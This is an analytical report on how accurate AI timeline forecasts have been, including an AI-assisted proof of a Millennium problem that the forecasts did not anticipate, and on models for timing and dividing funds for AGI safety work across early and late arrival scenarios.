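In ESPAI's version, the task is to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium problem. In 2023, respondents put this 27 years away, further than any of the other 38 tasks. In the 2024 round that Todd cites, they put it at about 2054.

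In 2025 LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. This is easier than solving one alone, because a person can do most of the work. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Murphy and colleagues found that the experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter putting the chance above 81% and another quarter putting it below 30%.

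Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) sets the strictest test, since it requires an AI "operating independently" to solve the problem and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the solution. In June 2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." OpenAI began with about 100 copies of the model and increased the number to as many as 10,000, which exchanged millions of messages. After about 88 hours they had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break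 down. The proof shows that they can, by describing a vortex that spirals inward and spins ever faster until the equations give an infinite value.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with the proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Clay Institute states the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system proved the two that amount to a disproof.

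Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had already spent nearly a year using AI to work on closely related problems. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they had a breakthrough on 15 August and that OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of OpenAI products helped train its models. The pair's possible influence on OpenAI's work matters for a question that requires an AI to work independently.

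In October OpenAI released 372 mathematics papers at once, which Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He said he found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger answer to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

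Alpöge published the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. A day later Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had to rule out several kinds of error:

- The code might prove something slightly different from the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools compared its final theorem with the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had vetted.
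- The code might not run for anyone else. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- Lean itself might contain a flaw. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, and two of them come with their own proofs that they can't accept a false one.

Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of the checkers took less than half an hour to check the proof. Forecasters used to worry that their question would stay open for years while referees read a proof this long.

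### Scoring the mathematics forecasts

Whether a forecast has come true depends on how its question defined success. Alpöge, who steered the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, starting from a simpler setting, credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the proof among results that came "with substantial help from AI systems", which is almost the same wording as LEAP's question.

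| Question | Forecast | Riemann hypothesis | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI: AI solves such a problem | 50% by about 2054 | Doubtful, since a person led the work | Yes |
| LEAP: AI solves it or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus: AI works independently, and a journal publishes the proof | 50% by December 2035 | No, since a person led the work | Only once a journal publishes it, and the rumours leave room for argument |

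The median expert forecast in LEAP scores 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040, where lower is better. Only the 2040 score is better than that of a 50% forecast. The most optimistic quarter of the panel, who gave a probability of at least 50% by 2030, scored far better.

The median ESPAI respondent gave the milestone a 50% chance of happening within about 30 years, and it happened after 21 months. How surprising that is depends on the chance respondents gave it in the early years. If the chance was the same every year, it was about 2.3% a year, or 4% by September 2026. Events that unlikely do happen, but hundreds of lesser problems were solved over the next ten weeks, followed by the Riemann hypothesis, and it is hard to put all of that down to luck.

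People much closer to the technology also failed to predict it. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. He credits only a few people with predicting the change, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". One correct forecast doesn't show that Schmidt can predict reliably, since someone will usually have predicted whatever happens.

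Mathematics may also be a special case. An AI working in Lean finds out at once whether a step is valid, so thousands of copies can try ideas and discard the failures without asking a person. Few other jobs offer such quick and certain feedback. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how quickly AI improved at mathematics, noting that as recently as mid-2025 the big news was that AI had matched the best high-school students.

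### LEAP's forecasts and Todd's comparison

LEAP's other questions about what AI can do have mostly gone the same way.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task, in hours of expert work, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
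| Share of work tasks done with AI help | About 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecast about software tasks is the most striking because panelists made it so late. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them in spring 2026, the record for these tasks was 1.5 hours. They expected the record to slightly more than double by December, but it doubled before the survey closed.

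Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted within six months usually took between six and 18. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the speed in its scenario. However, it underestimated revenue, forecasting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

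Todd's ranking is informal and includes his own forecasts. Company leaders rarely state probabilities, so he could not give them Brier scores, and a reader who picked different interviews might get a different delay. He is open about his own errors, though. Two of his five formal forecasts missed, and both predicted much slower progress than occurred. One cause was that he assumed a benchmark score that had risen from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%, when steady exponential progress would have taken it from 10% to 20%.

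### Why 2025 looked better than 2026

Epoch AI found that forecasters were about right on benchmarks, while Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. The two reviews covered different forecasters. Epoch AI's respondents had sought out a survey about AI progress, and most expected HLMI soon. They forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Months later, Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the LEAP panel did, forecast only 32% for the end of 2026.

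Epoch AI's respondents also forecast only a year ahead, and errors about growth rates compound. If an ability doubles every four months but a forecaster expects it to double every seven, the real figure will be 2.4 times the forecast after one year and about six times after two.

There is also reason to discount the 2026 verdict slightly, because many of LEAP's questions run to 2030 or 2040, whereas every question in Epoch AI's review had reached its deadline. If AI passes the forecast level early, it is immediately clear that the forecast was too low, but nobody can be sure that a forecast was too high until the deadline. Underestimates will therefore make up a larger share of the errors found in a review partway through the period than in one at the end. Todd's own forecast that AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out to be an overestimate.

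Even so, AI has already reached some milestones years earlier than forecast. Progress also sped up in 2024, and Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Forecasters who assumed a pace between the old one and the new one fell further behind each month that the faster trend continued. Both reviews found that forecasters had underestimated revenue.

### What the errors imply for AGI dates

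Correcting the researchers' HLMI date by the same proportion as their error on mathematics gives a date that has already passed without HLMI arriving. In October 2023 they expected a Millennium-type problem to take 27 years, and it took just under three. They put HLMI 24 years away in the same survey, so the same correction would reduce that to about 2.6 years, which is the spring of 2026.

The correction fails because HLMI requires every task. If T₁ is the year in which machines can do the first task, and so on through all n tasks, then

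T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Progress on a task changes the HLMI date only if that task would have been the last one AI learned to do. For example, if no robot can wire a new house until 2040, HLMI will not exist before 2040, however much AI improves at mathematics. Researchers wrongly expected mathematics to be one of the last tasks, so some other task must be, perhaps one in a manual trade. The laundry forecast suggests that researchers can be too optimistic about manual work.

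But the tasks are connected. An AI that can do original mathematics might also do much of the work of AI research, which would bring forward the dates for other tasks. The errors are also stronger evidence against late dates for AGI when it is defined, as in LEAP, to exclude physical work. Benchmarks in mathematics and software test part of what that kind of AGI must do, and LEAP's panelists have underestimated progress on both.

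Evidence from 2025 suggests that accurate short-term forecasts don't establish when HLMI will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that Epoch AI's respondents had a median HLMI date of 2030 and were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI later forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the benchmark results support their dates equally. Those who expected HLMI early did tend to forecast higher scores.

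Some evidence supports those who expect rapid gains on benchmarks but a late HLMI. Todd says AI has had no large effect on economic output or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results, though he expects some once people understand the ideas. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. The main evidence against Patel's view is that AI companies' revenue far exceeded what even the optimists in Epoch AI's survey expected.

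How much these errors should change a 2050 forecast depends on the reason for it. A forecaster who expected machines to struggle with hard reasoning for decades should now give a much earlier date, but one who always expected excellent test results long before AI could do whole jobs has little reason to change their date. ESPAI's published dates don't distinguish between these forecasters. LEAP's panelists explain their forecasts in writing, so its organisers could check how many of the late dates rest on an argument that results in 2026 have refuted.

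## How should a range of arrival dates affect what is funded now?

The median forecast date is the right target for preparation only if being a year late does as much harm as being a year early. Suppose a government wants an inspectorate that can test advanced AI systems and plans to have it ready by 2047, the median date for HLMI in ESPAI's 2023 forecast. If the forecast is accurate, there is a 50% chance that HLMI arrives before then. Opening the inspectorate a year early would mean paying staff who have little to inspect, while opening it a year late would leave powerful systems untested for a year.

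### Choosing a readiness date

Let a be the cost of each year of being late, b the cost of each year of being ready too early, and F(r) the probability that the AI exists by year r. Now consider moving the readiness date back from r to the following year. With probability F(r), the AI has already arrived, so the delay costs a. With probability 1 − F(r), it hasn't, so the delay saves b. Delay is worthwhile until the two balance:

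a × F(r) = b × [1 − F(r)]

which rearranges to

F(r) = b / (a + b)

A newsagent can use the same formula to decide how many papers to order when an unsold copy and a missed sale cost different amounts. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, b/(a + b) is one tenth, and the best date to be ready is the 10th percentile of the arrival distribution.

Preparing for the median arrival date can cost more than preparing for an earlier one. Suppose AI will arrive in 2030 (20% likely), 2045 (50%) or 2060 (30%), and each year the inspectorate is ready early costs $1 million, while each year it is late costs $9 million. Being ready in 2045, the median, has an expected cost of 20% × 15 × $9 million + 30% × 15 × $1 million, or $31.5 million. Being ready in 2030 has an expected cost of 50% × 15 × $1 million + 30% × 30 × $1 million, or $16.5 million. The earlier date costs about half as much,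 even though there is an 80% chance that the inspectorate would then have nothing to inspect for at least 15 years.

The 10% and 50% dates below come from Grace and colleagues, and the others from Adamczewski's reanalysis of the same survey.

| Cost of a late year, compared with an early one | Percentile to plan by | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times | 10th | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
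| Four times | 20th | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
| The same | 50th | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| A quarter | 80th | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

The median dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, but the dates that matter to a planner who is far more worried about preparing too late are only ten years apart. That planner can mostly ignore why researchers answer so differently about the two. The difference matters more to someone who loses more by preparing too early, although nobody should plan around a date as late as 2843.

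Planners need to redo the calculation as time passes. If 2027 ends without HLMI, a planner who has learned nothing else should rescale the remaining 90% of the probability to 100%. The new 10th percentile is where the original curve reaches 19%, or about 2031. The target moves four years later even though the planner still accepts the same forecast.

The rule is an illustration, and it depends on several assumptions:

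- Every late year costs the same. This fits a testing programme better than a catastrophe, where being late at all might cost a lump sum L. In that case a year's delay saves b if the AI stays away and loses L if it arrives during the year, so the best date is when the chance of arrival in the coming year reaches b/L. If L equals 50 years of early costs, the threshold is 2% a year. ESPAI's HLMI curve implies a little under 3% a year between 2027 and 2031, so this version also points to being ready by 2027.
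- The preparation doesn't go stale. A test designed for the systems of 2026 may be useless in 2040, and having to replace it raises b and moves the best date later.
- The planner can be ready in any year they choose, which ignores lead time.
- Preparing doesn't change when the AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can attract money and talent, which may speed development up, or provoke regulation that changes its course.
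- The forecast is sound, which is a large assumption for dates this distant.

Sarma and colleagues also advise planners not to treat forecasts as "point estimates to optimize around", which is easy to do with a formula that produces a single year. The formula is more useful for comparing what agencies lose by acting at the wrong time, because it shows that two agencies can accept the same forecast and rightly choose different dates. A labor ministry that can adjust its retraining schemes as jobs disappear loses less by being late than an agency guarding against engineered pathogens.

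### Projects that take years to finish

Most preparation can't be ready in whatever year the formula suggests. For a project that starts now and finishes in year t, the chance that it finishes before the AI arrives is

1 − F(t)

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP forecast implies that a project finishing in 2039 has about an 80% chance of being ready before AGI arrives.

Attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, so by their estimate AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the project is ready in 2039. A smooth curve through their 25% and 50% dates puts the chance of AGI by then at roughly 80%, which leaves the project about a 20% chance of being ready in time.

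The two groups defined AGI differently, and neither definition is harder to meet in every respect, so the gap between 20% and 80% is only a rough measure of how much they disagree.

Funders can use these percentages to compare projects. To be a better choice than a short project that is certain to finish in time, the 2039 project would have to do more than 1.25 times as much good under LEAP's forecast, and about five times as much under the attendees' forecast. A funder who expects AGI in 2033 can therefore still choose a long project, but it needs to be exceptional.

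The formula treats success as all or nothing. A researcher who finishes training in 2037 has 13 years to work if AGI arrives in 2050 and one year if it arrives in 2038, but the formula counts both as in time. Doctoral students also publish before they graduate, so their grants aren't worthless if AGI arrives before then.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to his own work in *Broad Timelines* (2026). After publishing a book on existential risk in 2020, he had thought there wasn't time for another to matter. Planning, writing and publishing a book and waiting for it to have an effect takes about five years. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, and he puts the chance of it arriving within five years at 1 in 5. A new book would therefore keep 80% of the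 value it would otherwise have, a much smaller loss than he had assumed.

His median date is 2038, so a ten-year project would keep a little over half its value. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. This applies to careers in general, but someone with two good options of similar value should usually take the quicker one.

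### Which work to do first

Ord took a different approach in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He used the median dates from Müller and Bostrom's survey to conclude that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, then asked which kinds of work would be worth more at the start of that period and which at the end.

His main reason to wait was what he called nearsightedness: it is harder to tell which work will help when the danger is further away. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of one kind of AI may learn that another kind mattered more, that laws would have helped more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

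Several other considerations favour starting early:

- Course setting means working out which direction to take. If a movement is training the wrong specialists, finding out in the first year saves more than finding out in the twentieth.
- Self-improvement covers education, better management and lasting political influence. Someone who gains a skill early has more years in which to use it.
- Growth means using work now to produce more work later. Invested money might double in two or three decades, but Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of later work.
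- Serial depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Builders can't start a skyscraper's tenth floor before its ninth, however many of them there are, and some research may work the same way. Ord was least sure of this one, since the business examples he knew involved delays of only a couple of years.

He concluded that people should concentrate on direction, skills and growth for the next decade and leave most technical research until later. He allowed exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real or makes the subject respectable to academics.

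The categories are still useful, but the schedule relied on the wrong percentile. In the same survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, eight years after Ord was writing. HLMI didn't arrive by then, so the omission did no harm. But a plan that leaves the technical work until the 2030s does badly if the danger comes in the 2020s, and that possibility was not negligible in the survey he used. A movement that has spent a decade recruiting also needs useful work for its recruits.

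### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

A year later, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added uncertainty about the date. He compared the problem of making AI safe if it reaches roughly human level within 20 years ("soon") with the problem of making it safe if that takes 20 to 70 years ("later"). He assumed that we don't know how hard either problem is. If the work needed could be ten researcher-years or ten thousand, each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success. An extra researcher is therefore worth much less on a problem that already has a thousand researchers than on one that has ten.

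In his first model, the value of a little extra work on the soon problem, relative to the later one, is

[p(S) / p(L)] × [n(S) / n(L)] × [r(L) / r(S)]

The first ratio compares how likely the two problems are. The second compares how well people today can tell what will help with each. The third compares how much work each will have received by the time it matters. The later problem's figure goes in the numerator because additional work is less valuable on a problem that will have received more.

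Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, eight for the first ratio and five for each of the others. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as later arrival, but work on it was worth about three times as much because much less work would have gone into it.

His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in everything done so far on a problem remains a 1% increase for as long as the field grows. The amount of future work then drops out, and the relative value is

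[p(S) / p(L)] × [h(L) / h(S)]

where h is the work already done on each problem. With a median of 3 for the second ratio, the answer is 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt deliberately made the two models err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay somewhere between them. He drew the modest conclusion that neither problem beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and leaned weakly towards doing more for early arrival.

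The inputs don't justify a much stronger conclusion. Combining the lowest estimate for each ratio in the first model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. He acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion, and that the result depended quite heavily on the assumption about doublings.

LEAP's forecast of a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 60% chance between then and 2100 would raise the first ratio from 0.22 to 0.33. That raises the first model's answer from 3.3 to 5 if the other medians still hold. The median estimate that later scenarios will receive ten times as much work as early ones is now the most doubtful, because many people have started working on early arrival in the past few years. If later scenarios will receive only three times as much, the answer falls to 1.5.

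He also saw a social reason why people might neglect early scenarios. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, anyone who spends twenty years preparing for that will look foolish 99 times out of 100. This was a good argument in 2015, when few people expected AI soon, but it is much weaker now that the heads of the largest AI companies predict human-level AI within a few years.

### How fast to spend

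A funder with savings also has to choose how much to spend each year. Saved money earns a return, but it does nothing for safety if AGI arrives before the funder spends it.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money set aside for the problem and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder divides its capital between research, influence over the companies building AI, and savings:

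change in money = returns on savings − spending on research − spending on influence

Spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence, with steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget makes research grow only 1.23 times as fast. Influence loses half its value in under three years and becomes more expensive as more groups compete for it. The two stocks combine into one measure of preparedness. As preparedness rises, the chance of success increases slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

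The funder then chooses the spending plan that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance of success if it arrives then. The last factor, with d at 2% a year, allows for other disasters that would make the work pointless. The integral covers the whole arrival distribution, so the plan doesn't depend on a single date. The problem has no simple solution, and Cook and Corlouer had a computer search for the best plan.

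The calculation starts with $4 billion growing by 20% a year at first, with the growth rate falling towards 8.5%. The table gives the average share of capital that the best plan would spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 25% | About 18% | About 15% |
| Medium | About 30% | About 12% | About 10% |
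| Hard | About 35% | About 8% | About 5–6.5% |

They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% a year, well below every figure in the table. A later median date lowers the best spending rate in every row, but the effect of difficulty depends on the date. With a 2030 median, a harder problem raises the best rate because there is little time to reach the steep part of the S-curve. With a 2050 median, a harder problem lowers it because the funder does better to save until it can afford to reach that part.

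The same curve can justify planning for an arrival date the funder thinks unlikely. If nothing affordable would help much before 2035, a funder who expects AGI in 2030 may still do best by saving for the chance that it comes later. Cook and Corlouer found that this made sense only occasionally. Spending fast despite expecting AGI in 2050 made sense when research was a poor substitute for influence and influence was quickly fading or becoming more expensive.

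The gain from better timing varies widely. Compared with spending 4% of capital every year, the best spending plan raised the chance of success by at least 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by under 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. These are relative increases, so a 2% gain would raise a 50% chance to 51%. A funder who expects late arrival and is pessimistic about the problem therefore has little reason to worry about the exact spending rate.

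The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook writes that he spent "at least five minutes" on each of his estimates, "sometimes no more". He and Corlouer think its most serious weakness is that it barely represents research funded by others. If universities and companies would solve the problem by 2045 anyway, one funder's savings matter much less. The model also treats the arrival date as fixed, so it can't be used to value spending that delays AGI.

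Their model also assumes that savings grow smoothly, with no chance of losing a major donor. More than half of the $32 billion that they counted as belonging to effective altruist donors was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after they published. Allowing for that risk would favour spending sooner, or at least holding the money somewhere safer.

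In every scenario in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, spending peaks after the single most likely year for AGI. This is partly because arrival distributions have long tails, so AGI could easily arrive later than its most likely year. In a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that Ord reproduces, AI as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks is most likely to arrive in 2028, but the chance of its arriving by then is only 27%. Under that forecast, a funder who had spent everything by 2028 would have a 73% chance of having nothing left while such AI was still to come.

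The 35% figure in particular shouldn't carry much weight. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also models this trade-off, and it never recommends spending more than 5% a year, even if AGI is expected soon. Both models support spending faster when the date is nearer, but their recommended rates differ by a factor of seven.

Some newer work concerns opportunities that expire. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't, since candidates were forming their positions before the November midterms and young people were choosing careers. It is an appeal for donations, so its urgency is unsurprising, but a smooth rate of return does leave out the fact that saved money can't influence an election that has already happened.

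*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (October 2026) models when to pause AI development for a fixed period and do safety research instead. If the pause comes later, researchers have stronger AI models to help them and what they learn has less time to go out of date, but the pause does nothing about dangers that come before it. The value of a pause depends on how fast people learn during it, how long it lasts and how much of that knowledge is still useful when the danger comes. This quantifies Ord's nearsightedness, and the best date for a pause is not necessarily the earliest.

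*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) is about a regulator who divides computing power between safety research and other uses. It points out that some safety research also makes AI more capable, a drawback that Cook and Corlouer mostly leave out. Learning how large this effect is would change which rules the regulator can reasonably adopt.

### Should early arrival get extra weight?

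One argument for giving early scenarios more weight than their probability is that fewer people can work on them. If AGI comes in 2029, only people already working on the problem can help, but if it comes in 2045, people now at school will be able to help too. It is also easier to see what would help in 2029, because the companies, governments and AI methods of that year will probably resemble today's. An early arrival may also be more dangerous because there would be less time to prepare, so there is more risk to reduce. Work done for an early arrival often remains useful if AGI comes late, whereas a training programme that takes fifteen years is little use if AGI comes early.

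The opposing case is that less can be done if AI arrives soon. In three years a funder can't found a research field, train a generation of officials or build trust between rival governments. Forethought's note on short timelines estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and a decade of growth at 15% would quadruple its resources. A later arrival would also leave time to correct mistakes about which dangers matter. Forethought adds that tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well before 2028, because new projects need staff who aren't yet available.

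Forethought also considers how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. Preventing one is worth less if a small group then seizes power, or if a pandemic follows. Its two authors separately estimated the chances of avoiding such failures if AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one by one author's estimates, and 54% more by the other's. Both also rated 2035 above 2045, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence over AI by 2045.

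Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may manage that, and so should concentrate on early scenarios. It thinks most funders can't, and so should plan for dates closer to 2035. For work on improving the future once people have avoided a takeover, it tentatively favours planning for dates around 2045.

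The numbers are guesses based on other guesses, and Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 ahead. It still makes sense to consider people and money separately, because a skilled researcher can start almost immediately, while a large new fund needs years to find and train people to pay. Forethought's ranking also leaves out how likely each scenario is, so it has to be combined with a forecast before anyone acts on it.

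Ord takes a similar position to Cotton-Barratt's for the world at large, but not for specialists. He thinks governments, universities and civil society should do more to hedge against an early arrival. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on an early arrival, though he admits that nobody has a full picture of their work. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the leading companies and the political parties in power could all be different, and plans that depend on the current ones would have to be redone.

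### A portfolio with two scenarios

A simple calculation can combine probability, neglect and how much can be done. Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between an early scenario, in which AGI arrives by 2039, and a late one, in which it doesn't. By the time it matters, others will have put $20 million into the early scenario and $200 million into the late one, the same tenfold ratio as Cotton-Barratt's median. As in his models, each doubling of a scenario's total funding adds the same amount to the chance of success.

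If the early scenario has probability p and receives x million dollars, the funder wants to make this as large as possible:

p × k × ln(20 + x) + (1 − p) × ln(300 − x)

The number k describes how much a doubling achieves in the early scenario compared with the late one. It is 1 if they are equally tractable and 0.5 if there is only time to do half as much. At the best split, the last dollar does equal good in both places:

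p × k / (20 + x) = (1 − p) / (300 − x)

If p is LEAP's 20% and k is 1, then x is 44, so the early scenario receives 44% of the money despite having only a 20% chance. The early total is then $64 million and the late total is $256 million, which makes the ratio of probability to total funding the same in both scenarios (0.2/64 = 0.8/256). The table gives the best early share for other values.

| Chance of AGI by 2039 | Equally tractable | Half as tractable | A quarter as tractable |
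|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (LEAP's experts) | $44 million | $16 million | Nothing |
| 35% | $92 million | $48 million | $18 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $87 million | $44 million |
| 80% (roughly the summit attendees) | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

Someone who accepts LEAP's forecast should therefore care a great deal about whether useful work is possible before an early arrival, because the answer changes the best share from 44% to zero. That question hardly matters for someone who shares the attendees' dates. Even if the two groups disagreed only about the forecast, they could recommend opposite portfolios.

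Avoiding an extreme split matters more than finding the best one. If the early scenario has a 20% chance and both scenarios are equally tractable, dividing the money in proportion to the probabilities puts $20 million into the early scenario and $80 million into the late one. This achieves about four fifths of the improvement that the best split would bring over putting everything into the late scenario.

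The split applies to a large funder or to the field as a whole. A donor with $10,000 is too small to change the totals, so they should give all of it to whichever scenario currently offers more per dollar. With the first set of numbers, that is the early scenario, because 0.2/20 is two and a half times 0.8/200. If everyone does this without checking what others are doing, the early scenario will soon receive too much.

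The example also shows the risk of choosing a plan by asking which mistake would feel worst. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact among the common errors. Suppose the funder compares each split with the one it would have chosen had it known the date, and picks the split whose worst shortfall is smallest. With equal tractability, it would put $71 million into the early scenario. Because this method ignores probabilities, the funder would put in the same amount even if the chance of an early arrival were 1%, when the best choice would be to put in nothing.

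Some projects, such as a government team that can evaluate AI systems, help in both scenarios. Because their value counts towards both, they can be a better use of money than a project that is slightly more effective in only one. A funder could start with projects that help in both and use the calculation for the rest of the money.

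## How should one plan when the surveys may be wrong by decades?

A planner who uses ESPAI's 2023 forecast in December 2026 is relying on answers that are more than three years old. The simplest update is to remove the years that have passed. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the 10% chance of arrival by then drops out, and the chance by 2047 falls from 50% to

(50% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) = 44%

The median date slips to the early 2050s.

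This calculation suits someone who has learned nothing since 2023 except that HLMI hasn't arrived. But the planner also knows that AI has solved mathematical problems decades before the same researchers expected, and that most forecasters have underestimated progress. To take this into account, start with the 44%, which is odds of 44 to 56, and multiply:

new odds = (44 / 56) × P(progress this fast, if HLMI comes by 2047) / P(progress this fast, if it comes later)

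If recent progress is 1.25 times as likely in a world where HLMI comes by 2047 as in one where it doesn't, the chance of HLMI by 2047 returns to 50%. If it is twice as likely, the chance rises to about 62%. The right ratio depends on why someone expected HLMI to take so long. A researcher who was waiting for machines to reason well should use a high ratio, while one who was waiting for good robots should use a ratio close to one. ESPAI did not record these reasons, so nobody can work out from the 2023 answers what respondents would say today.

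Other ways of shifting the date do no better. Keeping high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 24 years away, as it was in 2023, gives a date of 2050 now and would give 2060 in 2036. Between the last two published forecasts, the date moved 13 years earlier in 15 months, and extending that trend would put HLMI in about 2014.

Forecasters who follow the evidence closely also change their minds quickly, and in both directions. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his main date from about 2027 to about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that over the next three months he moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

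### How much weight should a survey get?

Sarma and colleagues compare surveys with three other kinds of forecast.

| Source | Central estimate | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers (ESPAI) | 2047 for HLMI, as of 2023 | Shows the range of opinion in the field | Slow, and sensitive to wording |
| Forecasting platform (Metaculus) | About 2033 for AGI in early 2026, compared with about 2070 in 2020 | Reacts within days to new models | Needs a narrow definition that someone can check, which favours early dates |
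| Computing-power models | About 2050 in the 2020 version of biological anchors, and about 2030 with newer trends | States its assumptions openly | Modest changes to the inputs can move the date by decades |
| Trend in task length | Week-long software projects between late 2026 and the late 2020s | Rests on measured performance | Covers a narrow set of tasks |

The choice of weights can matter a lot. ESPAI's curve puts the chance of HLMI by 2033 at roughly 25%, while Metaculus put the chance of AGI by then at 50%. A planner who gives the survey 80% of the weight and Metaculus the rest gets 30%, and reversing the weights gives 45%. The two forecasts disagree less than these figures suggest, because Metaculus's criteria for AGI are easier to meet than ESPAI's for HLMI.

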